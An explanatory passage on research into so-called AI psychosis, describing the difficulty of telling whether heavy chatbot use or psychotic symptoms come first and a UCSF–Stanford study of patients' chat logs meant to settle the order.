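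Such a study would still have to establish whether heavy chatbot use or psychosis came first. Someone who is becoming psychotic may turn to a chatbot because strange things seem to be happening, and psychiatrists in UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* call this a "chicken and egg" problem. They are working with Stanford University on a study of patients' chat logs. Logs from the months before the first symptoms could show whether heavy use began before or after the unusual beliefs. Patients may not remember the order, and *The Parallel Consultation* notes that some tell their doctors they use a chatbot but not what they have told it.
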